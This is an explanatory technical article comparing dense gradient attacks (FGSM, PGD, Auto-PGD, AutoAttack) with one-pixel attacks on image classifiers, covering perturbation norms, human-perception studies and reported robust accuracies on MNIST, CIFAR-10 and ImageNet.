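# FGSM and PGD compared with one-pixel attacks on image classifiers

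## What counts as a small change to an image?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. Attacks on image classifiers can make these alterations in two opposite ways. A dense attack may change every pixel, each by a small amount. The best-known dense attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which use the model's gradients to determine whether to raise or lower each colour value. A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, usually by any amount. The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, in which a search procedure picks a single pixel and gives it a new colour.

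Researchers who study FGSM and PGD and those who study one-pixel attacks both describe the result as a slightly altered image, but they measure the size of the change differently. Which of two changes counts as smaller can depend on the measure used.

### Images, classifiers and attackers

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each number as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so each value lies between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents an image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list x of 3hw numbers. A greyscale image needs only hw numbers.

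Three collections of images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.
- ImageNet holds millions of photographs, and attack papers mostly use it with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class from the list x. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x with true class y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

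Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters θ, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the image x. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation δ, within some allowed set, that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label. The input gradient is the obvious guide because it gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

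An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction changes to any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class. The difficulty depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

The attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), a white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, like an ordinary user, can only submit an image and get back a label or confidence scores. Each submission is a query, and researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries it uses.

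Robust accuracy and attack success rate both summarise an attack's results and are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and an untargeted attack changes its prediction on 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly under the attack, is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% when counting only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, as Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) do in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* Counting all 100 images, with the ten that were already wrong as successes, can give 55%.

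### Four measures of size

Let δ be the perturbation, the altered image minus the original, with one entry δᵢ for each colour value. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- the l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single colour value;
- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|, the sum of all the absolute changes;
- the l0 count, ‖δ‖₀, the number of entries that are not zero.

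The l1 and l2 norms are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the l-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. The larger p is, the more the value depends on the largest single change. The l0 count is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same instead of doubling it.

An epsilon budget is an upper limit on one measure of how much an image changes. FGSM and PGD usually limit the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, so they can alter any number of pixels. The one-pixel attack limits the l0 count, the number of pixels altered, and can change its pixel by any amount within the valid range.

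Papers differ in what l0 counts. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which any of the three colour values has changed. The software toolbox *Foolbox* (2017) counts individual entries, which are colour values in a colour image. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes l0 as a number of pixels but gives its maximum on CIFAR-10 as 3,072, the number of colour values. One recoloured pixel can therefore have an l0 of 1 in one paper and 3 in another, and an l0 of 30 colour values may mean anything from 10 to 30 pixels.

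### The same length, spread differently

Moving every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8/255, the usual benchmark budget for the l-infinity norm, produces a change with an l2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white, the largest change that a single pixel allows, produces almost the same l2 norm. Three colour values move by 1 each, so the norm is √3, or about 1.73.

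| Change | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Pixels touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 image, every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | 1,024 |
| 32 × 32 image, one pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |
| 224 × 224 image, every value by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 | 50,176 |
| 224 × 224 image, one pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |

On the small image, the two changes have almost exactly the same Euclidean length, but they differ in how widely they are spread. The single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the dense change by the l-infinity norm and about 32 times smaller by the l1 norm. Shirian and colleagues measure the spread by dividing the square of the l1 norm by the square of the l2 norm. This ratio, which they call effective support, is roughly the number of colour values changed. It is 3,072 for the dense change and 3 for the single pixel.

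The two changes are nearly equal in length only because of the image size. The Euclidean length of a uniform dense change grows with the square root of the number of colour values, while the length of a single-pixel change doesn't depend on image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, the dense change is three and a half times as long as the single-pixel one, even with half the per-value budget. An attacker with an l2 budget of 6.1 could turn twelve black pixels white.

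Changes with the same l1 norm can also be distributed very differently across an image. An l1 norm of 3 may be one pixel turned from black to white, or 3,072 changes of about 0.001 each, which are a quarter of one 8-bit level and would disappear when the image is saved. Shirian and colleagues took three existing l1 attacks, added a cap on the change to any one colour value, and reran them under both limits. Over 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained network and dataset, with caps of 32/255 or tighter, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate while spreading the perturbation over many more values.

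### What a budget stands for

An adversarial example must have the same true class as the original image, but no program can check this, and asking people about every candidate image would be slow. Researchers therefore limit the distance from the original to epsilon, and assume that every image within that distance has the same true class. Mądry and colleagues say they choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they leave better notions of similarity to future research.

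In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a good reason why a classifier should not respond to a dense perturbation if every entry is smaller than the precision of the image. An 8-bit image, for example, discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Carlini and Wagner came close to this limit when they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

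A budget (epsilon) of 8/255 is eight times the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, so storage precision can't justify calling it small. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon as high as 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that each pixel there roughly means ink or no ink and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. That reasoning is fair for MNIST but doesn't apply to photographs, so readers need to know the dataset to interpret an epsilon.

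One argument for preferring the l-infinity norm is that under l0, l1 and l2, images of different digits can be closer to each other than an image is to a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s. Under l0, the closest pair was a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 of 784 pixels. Their l-infinity distance is 1.0, the maximum, so a perturbation with an l-infinity budget well below 1 can't turn one into the other. He adds that l0 and l1 do better on other examples.

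Evidence from human viewers also supports limiting the number of pixels changed. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites a study of 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels distorted. That limit is 44 pixels on MNIST and 57 on CIFAR-10, far more than the single pixel changed in a one-pixel attack. However, a low count alone doesn't guarantee that an image stays recognisable, because it also matters which pixels change.

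Sharif and colleagues showed this with 399 participants, split into separate groups. Some labelled untouched images, and others labelled adversarial examples that an algorithm had made without trying to mislead humans. A further group saw images that were about as far from the originals as those adversarial examples, but altered to mislead people as well as the network. For l0, a member of the team made these alterations by hand in a photo editor.

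| Measure and size | Untouched images | Adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 4 to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. On MNIST, changing around 35 well-placed pixels made nearly everybody read one digit as another, but changing the same number chosen by an attack algorithm did not reduce people's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence about the usual budgets, because both sizes are more than three times those in the worked example above.

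Later work found the same failure at the benchmark budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) includes a picture of a house that human observers overwhelmingly labelled a road after each value was changed by at most 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the best CIFAR-10 network kept 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and people also misclassified much of the adversarial data that the network got wrong. Such images don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, because their class changed, but the benchmark still counts them as classifier errors. The problem mostly affects very robust networks, because ordinary networks fail after changes much smaller than those needed to make a picture look like something else.

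### Why no norm matches what people see

A perturbation can be required to preserve the image's class or, more strictly, to go unnoticed. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm predicts the point at which people notice a change. Participants viewed a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. Some perturbations followed the directions that FGSM and PGD had found against Inception v3. Others changed the red value of one pixel, scattered dots, a rectangle or the whole image. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

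The just-noticeable versions of a photograph did not all have the same size in any one norm, as they would have if people judged by that norm. On the panda, the median l1 size at which people noticed the FGSM pattern was about 120 times the size at which they noticed changes to 96 scattered pixels. The average change per altered colour value was about 4 levels out of 255 for the FGSM pattern and 31 for the scattered pixels. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 levels. This result somewhat understates how noticeable the one-pixel attack is, because one pixel is a far larger part of a CIFAR-10 thumbnail than of a 299 by 299 photograph, and the attack can change all three colours.

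Two of the comparisons rule out every norm of this family because they hold the number of changed colour values fixed at 288. On the cat, people noticed scattered red changes at a median strength of 62 levels, but changes around the eyes at 37. On the panda, the median was 57.5 when the changes fell on the red values of 288 pixels and 31 when they fell on all three colours of 96 pixels. The norms don't capture these differences because they add up or compare the entries of δ without regard to position. Shuffling a perturbation across the image therefore leaves all four measures unchanged, although a person may then see a line across a face instead of faint specks.

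Conversely, a slight rotation or shift of an image is hard to see but very large by every norm. For two such CIFAR-10 images, Sharif and colleagues report an l2 distance of at least 15.83 and an l-infinity distance of at least 0.87.

Even with the same norm and budget, some patterns of change are more visible than others. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, ten viewers were asked to pick the 20 images that seemed most altered from a set of 40. All 40 had been altered, using four attack methods with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The viewers picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because every image was altered, these percentages rank the methods but do not measure how often people would detect a change.

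Within one method, changes become easier to see as the budget grows. Volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tried to tell altered face photographs from the originals. They failed 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. These results give some support for calling l-infinity perturbations "imperceptible" at 4/255, but very little at 16/255. Even at 4/255, visibility depends on the viewing conditions. Sen and colleagues' participants, who could flip back to the original, noticed the FGSM pattern at about 4/255.

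Sen and colleagues also tested several measures, including structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The norm with p = 3 was the least bad approximation because it varied least across the just-noticeable images, though it still varied a good deal. In the worked example, this norm is 0.46 for the dense CIFAR-10 change and 1.44 for the single white pixel, which makes the one-pixel change about three times as large.

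## How do FGSM and PGD find a perturbation, and how often do they succeed?

The l-infinity norm suits an attacker who can compute gradients, even if it is an imperfect measure of what people notice. It limits each colour value separately, so the attacker can choose each change independently. FGSM changes all the values at once, using a single gradient. PGD changes them in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which takes more computation but usually succeeds more often.

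### One step along the gradient

Take an image x with true class y, and write g for the input gradient at x, with one entry gᵢ for each colour value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a linear approximation:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every |δᵢ| stays at or below epsilon. No term in the sum affects any other, so the attacker can maximise them one by one. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. For the whole image, this gives

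δ = ε · sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, which is ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the l1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it needs only one gradient, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can supply it.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the small terms add up. Suppose a network gives the true class of a CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.9, so the loss is about 0.1, and the gradient's entries have an average absolute value of 0.01. Over 3,072 colour values, the l1 norm of the gradient is then about 31. With a budget of 8/255, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.96, which would cut the probability of the true class to about 0.34. The average colour value contributes only 0.0003 to that rise. Random noise of the same l-infinity size has an expected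 first-order effect of zero because its positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a colour value that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly. This makes FGSM's perturbation dense. The attacker usually then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 to keep it a valid image. Clipping can waste part of the budget, since a black pixel can't become any darker.

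For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the desired wrong class as the label and steps against the gradient to reduce that loss.

For a two-class linear classifier, which computes a score wᵀx + b and chooses the class by its sign, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Moving every colour value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, the largest shift possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier of this kind to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after FGSM with an ε of 0.25.

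On deeper networks the linear formula is only an approximation, but it was good enough to defeat the networks of 2014:

| Classifier and data | Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, preprocessed CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier has a single linear layer. A maxout network has several layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The maxout network resisted slightly more often than the softmax classifier, but it was much more confident when wrong. The robust accuracies were 0.1%, 10.6% and 12.85%.

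For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the epsilon of 0.1 to images they had preprocessed so that the values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, rather than a tenth of the usual 0-to-1 brightness range (about 26/255).

The same problem exists in current software. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) point out in *Defense That Attacks* that one library's version of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, expects inputs between −1 and 1. An epsilon of 1 on that scale is about 128 levels out of 255, but a reader used to whole pixel levels would take it for one level. They put the rescaling inside every network they tested so that a given epsilon meant the same thing for all of them.

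### From one step to many

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict how the loss will change up to the edge of the budget. But a deep network's loss is curved, so a change that raises it at first may lower it when carried further in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines from several images towards their FGSM and PGD versions. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the original, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the budget. The difference often disappears when the budget is small enough, because the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance.

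Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method in 2016 to improve on FGSM's single step. It repeats FGSM with a small step size, recomputing the gradient each time, and clips the image after each step so that it stays within epsilon of the original (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

Mądry and colleagues recognised this as a standard optimisation method, projected gradient descent, applied to the negative of the loss. That explains why an attack that climbs the loss has "descent" in its name. Their version also begins at a random point and can run several times. For an l-infinity budget, it works as follows:

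1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current, already altered image.
3. Raise each colour value by a step size α where its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α where the entry is negative.
4. Move any colour value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value, and keep every value between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
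5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the prediction has not changed, restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs succeeds.

With xᵗ for the image after t steps and Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start and restarts. FGSM takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

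Consider one colour value that starts at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. It may end up anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. Suppose the random start puts it at 0.510, the step size is 2/255, or about 0.008, and its gradient entry stays positive:

| Stage | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | 0.510 |
| Step 1 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Step 2 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
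| Step 3 | 0.534 | 0.531 |

The third step overshoots the limit, so the projection returns the value to 0.531. The value stays there as long as its gradient entry is positive. If the other colour values have changed enough by the fourth step to make the entry negative, the value drops back to 0.524. FGSM would also have moved this value to 0.531, but it could not have lowered it afterwards.

The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. At 2/255 per step, a value that starts at the bottom of its allowed range needs eight steps to reach the top. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps to make adversarial examples for training and 20 for their hardest test on CIFAR-10. Awad and colleagues give ε/T as the general choice of step size for a run of T steps that starts at the original image. With that step size, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the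 same sign at every step, and projection onto the budget is never needed.

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as one FGSM attack, since both need one forward and one backward pass through the network. A run of 20 steps therefore takes about 20 times as much, and 20 such runs take about 400 times as much.

### The same attack with an l2 budget

An l2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a larger change to one colour value leaves less for the others. The attacker again maximises Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, but now the best perturbation of a given length points in the direction of the gradient itself:

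δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Under an L2 budget of ε, the first-order gain is ε‖g‖₂, the budget times the Euclidean length of the gradient g. PGD under this budget uses steps of α · g / ‖g‖₂ instead of α · sign(g).

If an image had only two colour values, with gradient entries of 0.4 and 0.3, an l-infinity step of size 0.1 would raise both values by 0.1. An l2 step of the same size would raise them by 0.08 and 0.06, in proportion to their effect on the loss.

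The projection is also different with an l2 budget. If the perturbation is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies all its entries by ε / ‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. For example, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so an l2 budget of 0.5 shrinks it to (0.3, 0.4). An l-infinity budget of 0.7 would reduce only the second entry, giving (0.6, 0.7). In both cases, the attacker also clips the perturbed image's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which never makes the perturbation larger.

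Epsilon values under the l-infinity and l2 norms aren't directly comparable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 for l-infinity and at 0.5 for l2. Spread evenly over the image, an l2 length of 0.5 amounts to only 2.3/255 per colour value, but an l2 attacker can put more of the change where the gradient is large.

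### Many maxima of similar height

PGD increases the loss step by step until it reaches a local maximum, where no small permitted step raises the loss further. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the perturbation budget, and a single run might stop at one where the loss is relatively low. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the highest loss within the budget was intractable and settled for the linear approximation behind FGSM.

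Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, running it each time until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks they had trained on adversarial examples, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. In a separate set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps.

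The runs found more than one maximum. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is an l2 distance of about 1.4, nearly the length of the dense perturbation in the earlier worked example. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Halfway between two maxima, the loss was lower than at either one but still well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

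Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

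The experiment supports the conjecture, but it covered only five images and a few networks from 2017. It also measured the loss, whereas an attack succeeds by changing the prediction. Restarts can still help because, of two maxima with nearly the same loss, one may cause a misclassification while the other doesn't. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, and 90.4% when an image counted as correct only if the network still classified it correctly after each of 20 runs. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%.

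### Better step sizes and better losses

Croce and Hein blamed many of plain PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. A fixed step is either too small to explore the permitted region or too large to settle on a maximum. In their tests, the loss stopped improving after a few steps, so PGD was not much stronger with 1,000 steps than with 100.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step size of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. It reviews its progress at set checkpoints, and in a run of 100 steps these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

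- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and could fall to 1/255 by step 70 if the attack halves it at every checkpoint. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum, which steadies the early, large steps. The user chooses only the number of steps.

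The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the others to 0, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 100 could make the gradient zero for many images without changing any predictions.

Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from an earlier paper. Nearly all entries of its input gradients were zero, and PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced its accuracy. Dividing the raw scores by a constant before computing the loss made PGD work. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients fail to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist.

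To avoid it, they proposed a loss that uses the raw scores directly. Let z_y be the score of the true class, z_other the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Logits are the raw scores. If the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong.

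One of the two changes helps more than the other. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. The margin loss, from Carlini and Wagner, is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class.

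| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin between raw scores | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD's step sizes lowered the average by between 0.8 and 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by more than four. The small gain on cross-entropy fits the conjecture that PGD already finds nearly the best maxima of that loss. The larger gain from changing the loss shows that maximizing cross-entropy is not always the best way to find a wrong prediction. PGD with cross-entropy did well on most of these networks but very badly on a few, which the averages don't show.

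No single attack worked on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

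An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under each of the four attacks. The settings are the same for every network, so a badly tuned attack is less likely to make a network look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks, and its figure for the other was 0.03 points higher. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone lowered it to 44.75%. On another network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. Plain PGD can therefore test some networks well but greatly overestimate the robustness of others, and a single PGD figure isn't enough to tell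 which has happened.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images per model, at several l-infinity budgets.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. It scored each attack by how close it came to this combined best result over the whole range of perturbation sizes, with 100% for an exact match. On five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, the average l-infinity scores were 97.6% for targeted Auto-PGD, 97.5% for Auto-PGD, 94.6% for the basic iterative method and 62.9% for FGSM. PGD ranked directly below the basic iterative method. Most of the improvement over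 FGSM comes from taking repeated steps, and refining the steps adds a few points. FGSM was about 90 times faster than Auto-PGD, taking 7.9 seconds compared with 711.5.

The choice of software mattered more than some of the differences between attacks. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured 97% for one library's version of Auto-PGD and 39.1% for the original code. They noted that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a third version scored only 77.5%. It did worse still under the l1 norm, where they traced the problem to its five random starts, which used up its allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

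### Success rates on undefended networks

The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues are a useful historical baseline because they cover several attacks on the same networks. Both networks were ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers, and had ordinary training. The budget was 8/255, and the figures are accuracies on the full test set:

| Network (2017) | No attack | FGSM | Random start, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
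|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider ResNet | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

FGSM succeeded on about 70% and 66% of the images that the networks had classified correctly before the attack, and 20-step PGD succeeded on 99% and 96%. A small random change before the single FGSM step already lowered accuracy by about eight points. Seven steps of PGD achieved most of the effect of 20.

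How far PGD outperforms FGSM depends on the perturbation budget. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on a small convolutional network that classified 98.63% of the MNIST test images correctly. Their PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. The last two columns convert the accuracies into success rates, again counting only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

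| Epsilon | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Success rate, FGSM | Success rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 14% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 39% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 72% | 94% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 98% | over 99% |

Neither attack achieves much at an epsilon of 0.02, and both succeed almost every time at 0.30. The difference between them is greatest at 0.15, where it is about 28 points of accuracy. Testing only the smallest or the largest budget could therefore make the two attacks look equally strong. At 0.30, PGD could not use its full budget everywhere, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.2.

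Hummel and colleagues repeated the PGD test at 0.15 with five random seeds. Accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the random start hardly affects a single run's overall accuracy. Restarts might still lower accuracy, because different runs may succeed on different images.

MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and the network withstood budgets that severely reduce accuracy on colour photographs. At an epsilon of 0.05, PGD succeeded on only 5% of the digits, even though that budget is almost 13/255, more than is usual for CIFAR-10.

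Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, are no safer than convolutional networks without a defence. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes FGSM results for one on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of about 97%:

| Epsilon | Accuracy, FGSM | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
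| 8/255 | 22.58% | 77% |
| 16/255 | 15.98% | 84% |
| 32/255 | 13.24% | 86% |
| 64/255 | 12.67% | 87% |

Making the perturbation budget eight times as large lowered accuracy by only ten more percentage points. A small drop is expected because FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the original image, which predicts the loss less accurately as the step gets longer. The remaining accuracy is also close to the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. The transformer worked on enlarged images with 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in an original CIFAR-10 image, so FGSM had far more values to change.

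In the same experiment, the reported accuracy under PGD was 97.28% at every one of these budgets, even after ten steps. This figure can't reflect PGD's strength or the network's robustness, because a single FGSM step cut the accuracy to 22.58%. The PGD perturbations changed only about a quarter of the colour values on average, whereas signed steps should change nearly all of them. The most likely explanation is that the steps followed the raw gradient instead of its sign and were too small to matter.

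*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports ImageNet results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. PGD reduced its accuracy from 62.1% to 1.1%, a success rate of about 98% on the images it had classified correctly. An attack using Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also reduced accuracy to 1.1%. On artistic and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 6.1%, and on sketches it fell from 39.7% to 5.0%.

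*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell similarly, from 81.48% without an attack to 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. The epsilon was 0.1, or about 26/255, which is more than three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and well into the range where people notice changes, although the paper calls the perturbations minimal.

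Much smaller budgets sharply reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Awad and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks against 20-step PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 5/255. The accuracy of their largest vision transformer fell from 72.35% to 54.65% at 1/255, 36.62% at 2/255 and 12.55% at 4/255. A network without adversarial training would normally do worse.

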